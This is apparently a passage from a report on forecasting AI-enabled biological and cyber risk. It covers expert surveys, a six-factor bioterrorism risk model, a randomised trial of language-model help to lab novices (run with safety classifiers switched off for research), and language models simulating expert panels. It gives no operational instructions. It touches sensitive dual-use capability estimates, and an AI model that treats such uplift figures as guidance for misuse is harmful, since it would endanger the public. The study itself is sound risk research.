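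Comparing 0.4% with 0.3% suggests that the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI. But screening would also hinder attackers who don't use AI. If it reduced the risk from them to 0.2%, AI would still be adding 0.2 percentage points. A legal requirement could also be evidence of other changes, since governments might introduce one because they had become more careful generally or because something had already gone wrong.

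### What "five times" means

The institute's medians rose fivefold, but a typical expert may not have thought the risk would rise fivefold, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose Ruth, Lewis and Dev estimate the chance of a cheating scandal, first overall and then assuming a chatbot passes the league's test. The table shows two sets of answers they might give.

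| | First set | Increase | Second set | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1% to 15% | 15 times | 0.3% to 15% | 50 times |
| Lewis | 3% to 3% | None | 3% to 30% | 10 times |
| Dev | 15% to 18% | 1.2 times | 10% to 10% | None |
| Median | 3% to 15% | | 3% to 15% | |

The medians rise fivefold in both sets, but nobody in either set expects a fivefold increase. The median of the individual ratios is 1.2 in the first set and 10 in the second. To find out how much difference a typical expert thinks the test result would make, an analyst has to calculate each person's ratio before taking the median.

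Estimating expected harm requires the average probability instead, which rises by about 6 percentage points in the first set and 14 in the second. The average of the 46 experts' probabilities may well be higher than the median at each step.

### The virology result that came early

Most participants also thought that a model would first outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test after 2030. Working with SecureBio, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 could match a top team by April 2025, about two months after the survey ended. Models had probably also achieved another of the 13 capabilities, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

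A team is a harder standard to beat than the individual virologists in SecureBio's own comparison, so the result is hard to dismiss as a quirk of one test-taker. But part of the forecasting error may have come from misjudging what AI could already do, as well as how fast it would improve. When the survey began, SecureBio had not yet published the test, so some participants may not have known that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could already outscore most individual virologists on it.

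The participants could have been wrong about when a model would pass the test and still have been right to forecast 1.5% if one did. If so, their answers imply that they should have raised their forecasts for 2028 from 0.3% to about 1.5% once they heard about o3.

But participants could also reasonably revise the 1.5%. A participant who expected the result in the 2030s may have imagined a model far better than o3 at everything else. When o3 matched the virologists without those other abilities, they might have concluded that the test was easier than it looked, or a poorer measure of danger than they had thought. If Lewis had expected only a brilliant chatbot to pass the league's test and a mediocre one passed, he would be right to draw the same conclusion about that test.

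This makes it awkward to tie a capability threshold to the test. A company that adopted such a threshold in early 2025 and trusted the typical forecast would have expected at least five years to prepare its safeguards, but would have had a few months. It would then have had to choose between acting on the threshold and deciding that passing the test did not show what its experts had thought it would. The second choice might be correct, but it is also convenient, so outsiders would have trouble telling an honest revision from an excuse. The company would be better off if it had asked its experts beforehand what they would conclude if an otherwise unremarkable model passed early.

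The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* describes a later survey in which most forecasters made the opposite mistake, overestimating how much models would help people in a laboratory trial.

### Righetti's six factors

Luca Righetti of GovAI divided a narrower version of the question into parts. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers only individuals and groups of up to five people who are not acting under the direction of a state or a terrorist organisation. He estimates the yearly chance that one of them causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths, and the expected number of deaths, by multiplying six factors:

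1. the number of people with a given level of education and enough money;
2. the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory;
3. the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside it;
4. the share who would try in a given year;
5. the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic;
6. the number of deaths if it does.

He makes separate estimates for about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with science or engineering degrees, and 200 million others. He sees good evidence for the first and last factors but little for the second, fourth and fifth. He had to use some distant comparisons. To estimate how long an attacker would keep trying, he drew on terrorism cases and the institute's survey, then checked the answer against studies of dieting, New Year's resolutions and gym membership. He concludes that each doubling of the time required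 roughly halves the number of people who persist.

Righetti then asks how the factors would change if AI crossed two capability thresholds. AI crosses the first if a randomised trial shows that it raises the share of science graduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. It crosses the second if a panel of judges rates AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. He specifies that the model in the trial could not replace a top machine-learning engineer. This reduces the signalling problem, because forecasters don't have to allow for AI that is rapidly improving itself.

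His estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05% if both thresholds are crossed. Multiplying his rounded figures gives nearly the same totals and shows where the increase comes from.

| Change, added to those above it | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rate rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Biologists' success rate doubles and other people's rises tenfold | 0.69% |
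| Science graduates and others become twice as likely to try | 1.14% |

The trial would measure only the rise in science graduates' success rate, which accounts for about a third of the total increase. Righetti inferred the rest. Nearly half comes from his assumption that more people will attempt an attack once they know AI makes success more likely. That assumption is plausible, but evaluators can't check it by testing a model.

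The second threshold adds nothing to these figures. Righetti assumes that AI's help with practical obstacles would be cancelled out by the lower average ability of the people who reach that stage. (His tables label this factor as the share of people who would be stopped, but the calculation works only if it is the share who would succeed.)

He also shows how strongly the factors interact. If 10% of science graduates could make a virus and nothing else changed, the model's estimate of yearly deaths would be below 10,000. If instead one in a million science graduates tried each year, it would be below 33,000. With both changes, it exceeds 100,000. An evaluator who studied ability and motivation separately and added their effects would badly underestimate the risk.

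Righetti reports that expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These figures are the medians of his simulation runs, but a risk threshold for expected harm requires the mean. If the results roughly follow a lognormal distribution, as his ranges suggest, the means would be about four times as high, at around 8,000 and nearly 60,000 deaths a year.

### Eleven reviewers and one draft

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the estimates in March and April 2025. Righetti selected the specialists from people he could reach, and deliberately included some whose published views differed. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended superforecasters who had given high-quality answers in its own survey, without telling him their views. He paid the specialists $1,000 and the superforecasters $400, and advised everyone to spend about five hours on the task.

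The reviewers read a draft of his reasoning and gave a 5th and 95th percentile for each factor. They then used an interactive version of the model to see what their answers implied, and gave a final estimate, which could differ from the model's result. This step was a precaution, because people estimating long chains of factors often forget that someone who has passed one obstacle is probably better than average at the next, which makes the product too low. One reviewer still found laboratory and operational success "too intertwined" to estimate separately. Righetti then circulated a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and the reviewers could revise their own answers.

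| Median estimate | Righetti | Six specialists | All 11 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, baseline | 0.15% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| With both AI thresholds crossed | 1.05% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Expected deaths a year, baseline | 2,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| With both AI thresholds crossed | 14,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 |

Righetti describes the medians as similar, and the estimates on each line are within a factor of 2.5 of one another. But the increase from AI matters most for a capability evaluation, and expected deaths rise by 12,000 a year on Righetti's figures and by 2,000 on the specialists' medians. The specialists' individual increases may have been larger or smaller, since a difference between medians can mislead, just as a ratio can. Still, Righetti and the specialists agree much less about the effect of AI than about the overall level of risk.

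Individual reviewers also disagreed widely, which the medians do not show. For several factors, one reviewer's range from the 5th to the 95th percentile did not overlap with another's. Several thought that people with technical training were less likely than others to become terrorists, and two argued the opposite. Righetti combined the ranges by taking the median of the 5th percentiles and the median of the 95th percentiles. The specialists' combined range for the yearly chance of an epidemic with both thresholds crossed was 0.08% to 4.3%. Like averaging quantiles, this method usually gives a narrower range than a linear pool would.

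The reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning and estimates before giving their own, so their similar medians do not independently confirm his figures. Suppose a reviewer would have put the baseline risk at 0.015%, a tenth of Righetti's estimate, without seeing his, but after seeing it settled halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. The reviewer's answer would be about 0.05%, and a tenfold disagreement would look threefold. Righetti acknowledges that he accepted some anchoring in exchange for better-informed reviewers. His choice of specialists also affects what their median can show, since a panel that includes both worried and sceptical people will tend to have a median near the middle.

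The institute's larger survey is a better check in one respect, because its participants did not see Righetti's estimates. He says he didn't know the survey's median of 0.3% when he arrived at 0.15%, but he used its answers to related questions when he estimated laboratory success, motivation and the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic. The five superforecasters had taken part in the survey too. The two figures also measure different things. The survey included accidents and attacks by states and larger groups, which should make its figure higher, but counted only epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, which should make it lower. The figures agree to within a factor of two, but that could easily be a coincidence.

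The review was more useful for finding faults in the model. Both groups of reviewers thought that an attack's chance of becoming an epidemic depends on the attacker's training, whereas Righetti had used the same chance for everyone. The superforecasters' range for how often science graduates would attempt an attack was about three times as high as his. Independence matters less for comments like these, since a reviewer has to read the draft to find its mistakes. To test the totals, he would have needed other reviewers who made their estimates without seeing his numbers. His reviewers did spend about ten minutes making quick estimates before working through the evidence for each factor. Comparing those estimates with their final answers would give some idea of how much the draft had influenced them.

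## Expert forecasts checked against a laboratory trial

Researchers have no record of AI-assisted epidemics to check forecasts against, but they can test one of the steps those forecasts depend on. In the summer of 2025, the research non-profit Active Site ran a trial to test whether language models help novices do laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were available.

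### The trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not language models. The other 77 could use both, including the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

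Participants had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers divided them into groups. They then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with all the equipment they needed but no instruction except in safety. The people who judged their work did not know who was in which group.

The researchers set five tasks using low-risk materials. Their main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which together stand in for the work of making a virus. Five participants with internet access alone (6.6%) and four with access to models (5.2%) completed all three. The difference was not statistically significant.

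### What the trial could detect

This result does not prove that the models had no effect. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from models cutting novices' success rate by three-quarters to models more than doubling it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could substantially change the comparison.

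The trial was too small because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%.

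The trial is better evidence against a very large effect. The 95% interval runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with models to 6.9 points better. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, had set his first capability threshold at a 10-point rise. The trial's participants and tasks were different, but its main result does not suggest that mid-2025 models had reached that threshold.

The results for separate tasks were more favourable to the models.

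| | Planners' assumption: internet only, with models | Result: internet only, with models |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53%, 58% | 55%, 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5%, 85.5% | 18%, 16% |
| Virus production | 42%, 63% | 12%, 18% |
| All three | 18.8%, 40.4% | 6.6%, 5.2% |

The group with models also did slightly better on the two tasks outside the core. None of these differences was significant among all 153 participants, though cell culture came close (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the cell-culture difference was significant (80% against 63%). This result is weaker evidence than it looks because it was one of several comparisons and leaves out people who dropped out after the groups were formed.

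Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps. On 21 of them, the completion rate was higher in the group with models than in the group without. These results are far from independent, since the same people attempted all the steps and had to finish the early ones to reach the later ones. The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% chance that the effect was positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it needs confirming. Mid-2025 models most likely helped novices a little.

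A risk model that treated the three tasks in the table as independent would have underestimated the internet group's success more than fivefold. Multiplying that group's three success rates gives 1.2%, but 6.6% of the group completed all three tasks. For the group with models, the product is 2.0% and the actual figure was 5.2%. Part of the gap arises because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Able and persistent people also tend to do well across tasks, the pattern Righetti warned his reviewers about.

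### What the forecasters expected

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Each forecaster predicted what share of each group in the laboratory trial would complete all three core tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
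| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups overestimated both the novices and the models.

Chance could explain some of these errors but not the largest ones. If the true success rate without models were 12%, five or fewer of 76 people would succeed about 9% of the time. If the true rate with models were 16%, as the typical superforecaster thought, four or fewer of 77 would succeed only about 0.4% of the time. So even the superforecasters, the most accurate group, clearly overestimated how often people with models would succeed.

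The virologists' largest mistake was in forecasting how novices would do without AI. They expected 30% to succeed with only the internet, more than four times the actual share. Virologists usually see beginners work under a supervisor, so they may have little experience of what people can do alone. The trial's planners had run pilots and consulted experts, but their assumptions were less accurate than the median forecasts.

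The virologists predicted relative uplift rather well. Their medians imply that models would make success 1.3 times as likely, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The ratio for the core tasks was 1.32 in the pooled analysis. A ratio of two medians may not describe any one person's view, and the trial did not measure the ratio precisely enough to rule out a doubling. Still, a panel's baseline and its estimate of uplift can be wrong in different ways, so organisers should ask for both and score them separately.

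### How firm the ranking is

Parry and colleagues ran four tests of whether the differences between groups of forecasters could be due to chance. None was significant at the 5% level.

| Comparison | Condition | Medians | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists against everyone else | With models | 40%, 20% | 0.065 |
| Virologists against everyone else | Internet only | 30%, 10% | 0.179 |
| Superforecasters against all experts | With models | 16.2%, 40% | 0.239 |
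| Superforecasters against all experts | Internet only | 8.2%, 20% | 0.727 |

These were t-tests, which compare means, but the figures beside them are medians. A few very high forecasts can greatly shift a group's mean and make a t-test insensitive, so the groups' typical members may have differed more than the p-values suggest.

The team also resampled the forecasters, repeatedly drawing new groups at random from the people who answered, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculating the medians each time. In more than 75% of the runs, superforecasters gave the lowest forecasts for both conditions, biosecurity experts came next and virologists gave the highest. Parry and colleagues call the ordering robust, which seems too strong if as many as a quarter of the runs produced a different order.

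A third result favours the superforecasters more clearly. The team scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial, using a rule that rewards both accuracy and precision, and picked out the top 15 people. (Parry and colleagues say this cutoff was arbitrary.) Ten of the 15 were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist. If the three groups had been equally good, the chance of at least ten superforecasters among the 15 would have been about 1.6%, and the chance of no virologists about 1.5%. So the superforecasters probably did better on this trial, but it is less clear that the biosecurity experts beat the virologists.

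The 12 questions all concerned one trial, so they share a common cause of the kind Calleo warns about. Anyone who expected little of novices in general would have scored well on most of them. Superforecasters also guessed low in 2022 about AI's progress on benchmarks, which made them less accurate than the experts. One trial can't show whether the more accurate forecasters understood laboratories better or just tend to expect less than others.

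### Outbreak forecasts before and after

The same people forecast the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%. The summary of the results says that most forecasters slightly lowered their predictions, but only 40% of the 65 did.

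Forecasters who mainly fear accidents, governments or trained biologists could reasonably leave their outbreak forecasts unchanged, because they learn little about those risks from a trial of novices. Participants cut their estimates of novices' ability to make a virus by more than they cut their outbreak forecasts, which suggests that they took the result seriously but saw novices as only part of the risk.

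Parry and colleagues also asked what participants would conclude from a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 5% of the group with models succeeded, the median forecast for an outbreak was 0.3%. If 25% succeeded while the internet group stayed at 5%, a fivefold uplift, it was 0.7%. If 50% succeeded, it was 1.3%. (In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier epidemic survey, experts gave 1.25% on the supposition that AI let half of non-experts make influenza.)

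These three answers lie close to a straight line. On this line, the risk is about 0.2% if no novices succeed and rises by roughly 0.02 percentage points for every extra 1% of novices who do. If the medians described one person's beliefs, that person would think about two-thirds of the risk at a 5% success rate had nothing to do with novices' skill. This would help explain why a fivefold uplift only roughly doubled the forecast.

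The answers are harder to reconcile with the first survey. In that survey, the median participant expected 27% of the group with models to succeed but put the risk of an outbreak at 0.3%. Once people had learned to expect a much lower figure, a result of 25% might have alarmed them more because it would signal rapid progress in AI generally. Or they may not have connected the two answers, as Williams suspected of some participants in the 2022 tournament.

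### Why the answers moved together

In the first survey, the middle half of the outbreak forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range was much narrower in the second survey. Parry and colleagues say that seeing the trial's result and one another's forecasts seems to have built consensus. At least three things could explain the narrowing: participants learned from the result, they moved towards one another, or the people with unusual views dropped out.

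Dropout is unlikely to explain a large change. Among 77 answers, the quartiles fall between the 19th and 20th from each end. If the 12 people who left had given the six lowest and six highest answers, the new quartiles would have fallen about three places further in. That would usually narrow the interquartile range only a little, though the effect could be larger if there was a wide gap between answers at that point. The analysts could settle this by comparing the first and second answers of the 65 people who remained.

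Learning and conformity are harder to separate because participants saw both the trial result and each other's forecasts. Suppose Ruth puts the chance of a cheating scandal in the quiz league at 0.01%, then hears that chatbots help cheats less than she thought. This gives her no reason to raise her forecast, so if she raises it to 0.1%, she has probably noticed that Lewis and Dev gave higher figures, or has heard other news. Nine participants raised their outbreak forecasts after a result that most people found reassuring, so the result can't easily explain every change.

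Forecasters who move towards other people's forecasts aren't necessarily making a mistake, but the range can narrow without anyone having learned anything new about epidemics. In a fairer test, some participants would have seen only the result, some only the other forecasts, some both, and some neither. Without such a test, an organiser should report the original range alongside the later one.

### Forecasts for newer models

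The second survey also collected forecasts for repeats of the trial with the same design and updated models. The median forecast for the group with models was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%, and in a group of 77 people, only a result of five successes falls in that range. Even if the true rate were exactly 7%, the trial would produce exactly five successes only about 18% of the time. The range shows how closely people's best guesses agreed, but it doesn't account for chance in a small trial, so it isn't a range in which the result will probably fall.

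The close agreement is also worrying because there is now reason to expect more uplift. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report that researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' laboratory notes and conversations with the models. They found that the models often gave wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The forecasters who had overestimated the 2025 models may have corrected too far.

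Access to models has already shown a much larger effect on tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), it raised novices' accuracy on biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. The odds of a right answer were 4.16 times as high with access, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with and without access scored about the same on one test, which required long written answers on virology. The contrast with the laboratory trial is another example of the inference gap.

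Active Site seems to have gone ahead with a second trial. According to MATS's *Active Site*, a page for prospective research fellows, the group expects data from a new novice study in 2026. The results do not yet appear to be public. If the design is close enough to the original, the study will give the first real check on the 7% forecast. It would need to be much bigger to detect a small change, though. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 7% to 11% would require more than 600 people in each group.

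Researchers may also have to change the comparison group in trials as people who don't use AI become harder to find. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which every participant used AI and the researchers randomly assigned the model. The task was to speed up a program for training AI, so the result does not measure uplift in biology. People with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours. A biological version could show whether each new generation of models adds uplift, but it would not provide the no-AI baseline that many risk models use.

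### One trial and the choice of experts

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to an account by one of its senior authors published by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running. The author recommends running such trials about twice a year to check whether results from the quicker tests that companies use before each release still mean what people think they mean.

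Collecting forecasts before each trial would add little to that cost. It would also stop experts from deciding afterwards that they had expected the result, and it would produce seed questions much closer to AI misuse than the political violence questions in the Delft data. But if each trial counted as one independent question, running two trials a year would take five years to provide the usual ten. Trials of different skills, with different kinds of participants, would be more useful than repeated questions about the same three tasks.

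For now, the result is a reason for organisers not to rely only on virologists to estimate what novices can do. It doesn't justify replacing them with superforecasters, who did about as well as domain experts on the 38 resolved questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Virologists may also be needed to judge which tasks matter and whether a plan would work, and the trial did not test those judgments.

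*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) examined forecasts from 100 projects and found that people overestimated treatment effects on average, as they did in the laboratory trial. Expertise in a field did not make forecasts more accurate, which supports the same caution about credentials. More confident people tended to be less accurate, but people who did well on one study tended to do well on others. This suggests that selecting experts by their scores could work, provided the scores come from many studies.

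Accuracy about the trial is a much weaker guide to who is right about epidemics. The 15 best forecasters of the trial did about equally well on it but disagreed widely about the risk of an outbreak. Their median outbreak forecast was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone, and the middle half of their forecasts ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a range of more than 70-fold.

The trial bears mainly on one of Righetti's six factors, the share of people who could make a virus in a laboratory. An organiser could reasonably give more weight on that factor to the people who forecast the trial best. To give them more weight on the total risk, the organiser would need evidence that people who are good at estimating one factor are also good at estimating the others.

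## Language models used as simulated experts

The nine specialists on the ransomware panel covered only one of SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios. The other eight required thousands more estimates, so the team used a language model to simulate the experts.

Language models are appealing as simulated experts mostly because they save time and money. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, mention a safety assessment of five American nuclear plants that took several hundred experts several years. They also repeated SaferAI's ransomware study with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in place of the nine human experts, which took 11 minutes and cost $11. Researchers can rerun a panel this cheap whenever they find new evidence or someone objects to the wording of a question.

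### How a simulated panel works

The organiser writes several personas, which are short descriptions of invented experts. For cyber questions, Lorenz and Fritz adapted SaferAI's personas: a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat-intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. The organiser gives each persona to a separate instance of a language model, along with the question, the baseline and the background information. The model returns an estimate, a range and its reasons. In *Scalable Delphi*, another instance, acting as mediator, then summarises the answers anonymously, and each simulated expert can revise its answer.

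Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for all five personas. Their prompt told the model to break the benchmark task into steps, judge how hard each was, make a first estimate, consider what its range implied and then give a final answer. They used a single round because a second round had not noticeably improved the estimates in early experiments. One human specialist checked all the results for implausible ones.

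### SaferAI's comparison on ransomware

The simulated experts' probability estimates differed from the human estimates by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. Both panels started from the same baselines, which makes this agreement less impressive. If the baseline is 50%, the humans say 55% and the simulated experts say 52%, the two answers differ by less than 6%, but the simulated panel predicts less than half as much uplift. It would help to know how close the baselines themselves were to the human estimates.

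The simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the human experts'. These gaps multiply when the estimates are combined, so a panel that halves the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack will estimate an eighth of the harm. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated panel's, and Murray and colleagues warn that the simulated results may be systematically too low.

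The simulated experts' answers also varied less. That could be real agreement, or the five personas could be too similar to produce different opinions. The humans became more uncertain about extreme outcomes as the imagined AI became more capable, while the simulated experts showed no clear pattern.

Sometimes the simulated experts assigned less uplift to a more capable AI. This contradicts the question's premise that each AI can solve everything the previous one could. Murray and colleagues suggest that the estimates may have reflected how relevant the named task was to the attack, or that the model's judgment of difficulty may have been more accurate than their ranking. The estimates are mistaken under either explanation. They also point out that the humans saw all the tasks together, which may have nudged them towards rising answers. This kind of mistake is easy to detect automatically.

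A subtler problem affected the scenarios that had no human panel. In two of the nine, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the results implied that the AI of the time *reduced* the risk. The simulated experts' reasons included the friction and misleading advice that an AI tool might cause. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean. Suppose the baseline is a best guess of 200 attackers with fitted ends of 100 and 1,000, which gives a mean of 317. A simulated expert who raises the best guess by 10%, to 220, but gives ends of 150 and 290 lowers the mean by 31%, to 220.

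### Predicting scores that are already known

Nobody knows the right answers to SaferAI's questions, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. They took AI agents' published scores on three hacking benchmarks, hid one score at a time, and asked five personas to estimate it from the others. The third benchmark, CyberGym, uses 1,507 real software vulnerabilities. The table gives the correlation between estimates and true scores, with the average error in percentage points in brackets.

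| Model playing the experts | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.97 (5.7) | 0.97 (4.5) | 0.91 (5.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.95 (6.1) | 0.98 (4.9) | 0.93 (4.9) |
| GLM-5 | 0.96 (6.3) | 0.97 (4.2) | 0.94 (5.0) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.96 (5.9) | 0.98 (4.0) | 0.92 (5.8) |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 0.94 (7.3) | 0.74 (10.8) | 0.86 (6.0) |

The panels did better than guessing the average of the remaining scores, which gives errors of 12.3, 20.0 and 16.7 points. However, the BountyBench correlations make the panels look more accurate than they were, because agents fix flaws far more often than they find them. A forecaster who knew only the average for each type of task would reach a correlation of 0.79. Within each type, the average correlation was 0.71.

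Lorenz and Fritz also tested whether the panels used the evidence. When they hid the names of the agents and the benchmarks, the correlation fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Guesses near the average would tend to produce a negative correlation, since hiding a high score lowers the average of the rest. Most of the improvement came from revealing the agents' names, and describing the benchmark hardly helped. The panels did well largely because the models knew how other AI systems compare, which is different from knowing what criminals would do with those systems.

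The ranges were much worse than the best guesses, containing the true score in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz say that readers should not treat the ranges as calibrated intervals, which is a serious limitation for a risk model that needs full probability distributions.

The models might have remembered the scores. BountyBench and CyberGym came out after the training data of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 ended, but an early version of Cybench came out before. Lorenz and Fritz therefore asked both models to recall the Cybench scores with no other information. The errors were 18.9 points for GPT-5.1, about four times as large as in the main test, and 13.4 for Opus, about three times as large. When they then looked only at scores published after each model's cutoff, the errors were slightly higher than in the main test, at 5.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 6.7 for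 Opus. The second check is stronger, because a model that can't recite a score might still be helped by having seen it, but it covers only 11 agents for one model and eight for the other. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 came out after all three benchmarks, so memory could still explain their results.

### Comparisons with three human panels

The first comparison was with the Cybench pilot by Murray and colleagues, in which two groups' estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by an average of 5.0 points. Lorenz and Fritz note that this is closer than the two human groups were to each other, but it also means that GPT-5.1's estimates were on average at least 11.6 points from Group B's. If Group B was right to doubt that puzzles resemble real attacks, GPT-5.1's estimates were closer to those of the group that was wrong. Opus gave even higher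 estimates, which were 12.8 points from Group A's.

Both models differed most from the humans on a task that had taken people a long time mainly because it was tedious. The human groups' estimates averaged 39% and 30%, while the models' estimates were between 51% and 61%. The specialists' estimates for this task seem to reflect something that the simulated experts' estimates did not.

In the ransomware study, both models came close to the human medians on probabilities. The number of attacks was another matter. These are the final medians for an AI that can solve the hardest task:

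| | Baseline | Humans | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the medians gives roughly 12,000 attempts a year for the humans, 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 158,000 for Opus. SaferAI's simulated experts had erred on the low side, so simulated panels do not consistently err in one direction, and their estimates depend on which model plays the experts.

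The models' written reasons did not explain why they disagreed. Both models mentioned limits such as law enforcement and a crowded market in every final answer about these two quantities, yet one model's estimate of the number of groups was more than six times the other's. Lorenz and Fritz classified 1,862 written reasons, human and simulated, by the kinds of argument they contained. Adding the kinds of argument to the panel and the question explained only about 2% more of the variation in uplift.

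Reasons were more useful for a third quantity, the ransom. The experts' worksheet listed an average payment of $550,000 and a payment rate of 30%. Four of the five personas on each model multiplied the two and started from about $165,000, while the humans started from $550,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to cover only victims who pay, GPT-5.1's median first estimate at the lowest capability level rose from $180,000 to $575,000. Opus's written reasons had not mentioned the multiplication, which appeared only in its longer reasoning traces, and an organiser may not always be able to see those.

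Lorenz and Fritz treat the humans' reading as the intended one. However, the original question asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks, which literally includes attacks whose victims pay nothing. Unless the risk model applies the payment rate elsewhere, the simulated experts were right and the humans' figure was more than three times too high. The same ambiguity may explain part of SaferAI's result, since $165,000 is 70% below $550,000, and 70% was the largest gap SaferAI reported. This is only a guess, because SaferAI used a different model and different prompts.

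The discussion round made this problem worse for Opus. The only Opus persona that had started from $550,000 saw the others' average, called itself "an outlier on the high side", and cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000. The equivalent GPT-5.1 persona kept its estimate and correctly explained why it differed from the others. Simulated experts can evidently give in to the majority, as human experts can.

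The third comparison used a 2019 study in which specialists forecast how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea level. For 2050 under strong warming, the models' medians were about 65 millimetres, and the human median was 120. For 2300, the two models differed by a factor of 2.6. The study came out before the models' training ended, so they may have seen it, but if they did, their answers still didn't match it. Lorenz and Fritz then gave newer measurements to GPT-5.1, and its medians fell by 11 to 28%. This shows that a simulated panel can easily take in new evidence, but not that the new figures are better.

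### Cooke's weights for several models

If the choice of model matters this much, an organiser could use several and weight them by their scores on seed questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, July 2026) tries a version of this based on Cooke's idea. Each model gives a probability to every option in a multiple-choice question, and its score s is the average logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the right options. Its weight is proportional to exp(s), which replaces Cooke's formula of statistical accuracy times informativeness. A model that always gives the right option 80% therefore gets twice the weight of one that always gives it 40%. Zheng and Zhang calculate separate weights for each subject.

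They used a fifth of the questions in each subject as seed questions and tested the weights on the rest. One panel had three leading models of similar ability, and the other added four more varied ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Panel and test | Equal weights | Cooke-style weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three similar models, MMLU | 93.9 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
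| Three similar models, MMLU-Pro | 86.0 | 88.0 | 87.8 |
| Seven mixed models, MMLU | 92.1 | 94.3 | 93.5 |
| Seven mixed models, MMLU-Pro | 83.8 | 87.8 | 88.0 |

Weighting helped more when the models differed more, which fits the evidence from human panels. Even so, on the harder test the weighted panel of seven did no better than its best member alone. The largest gains came when Zheng and Zhang added artificial experts that were confidently wrong about one subject, a more obvious failure than real models usually show. When these experts failed on economics, the panel answered 67% of economics questions correctly with equal weights and 89% with the new weights.

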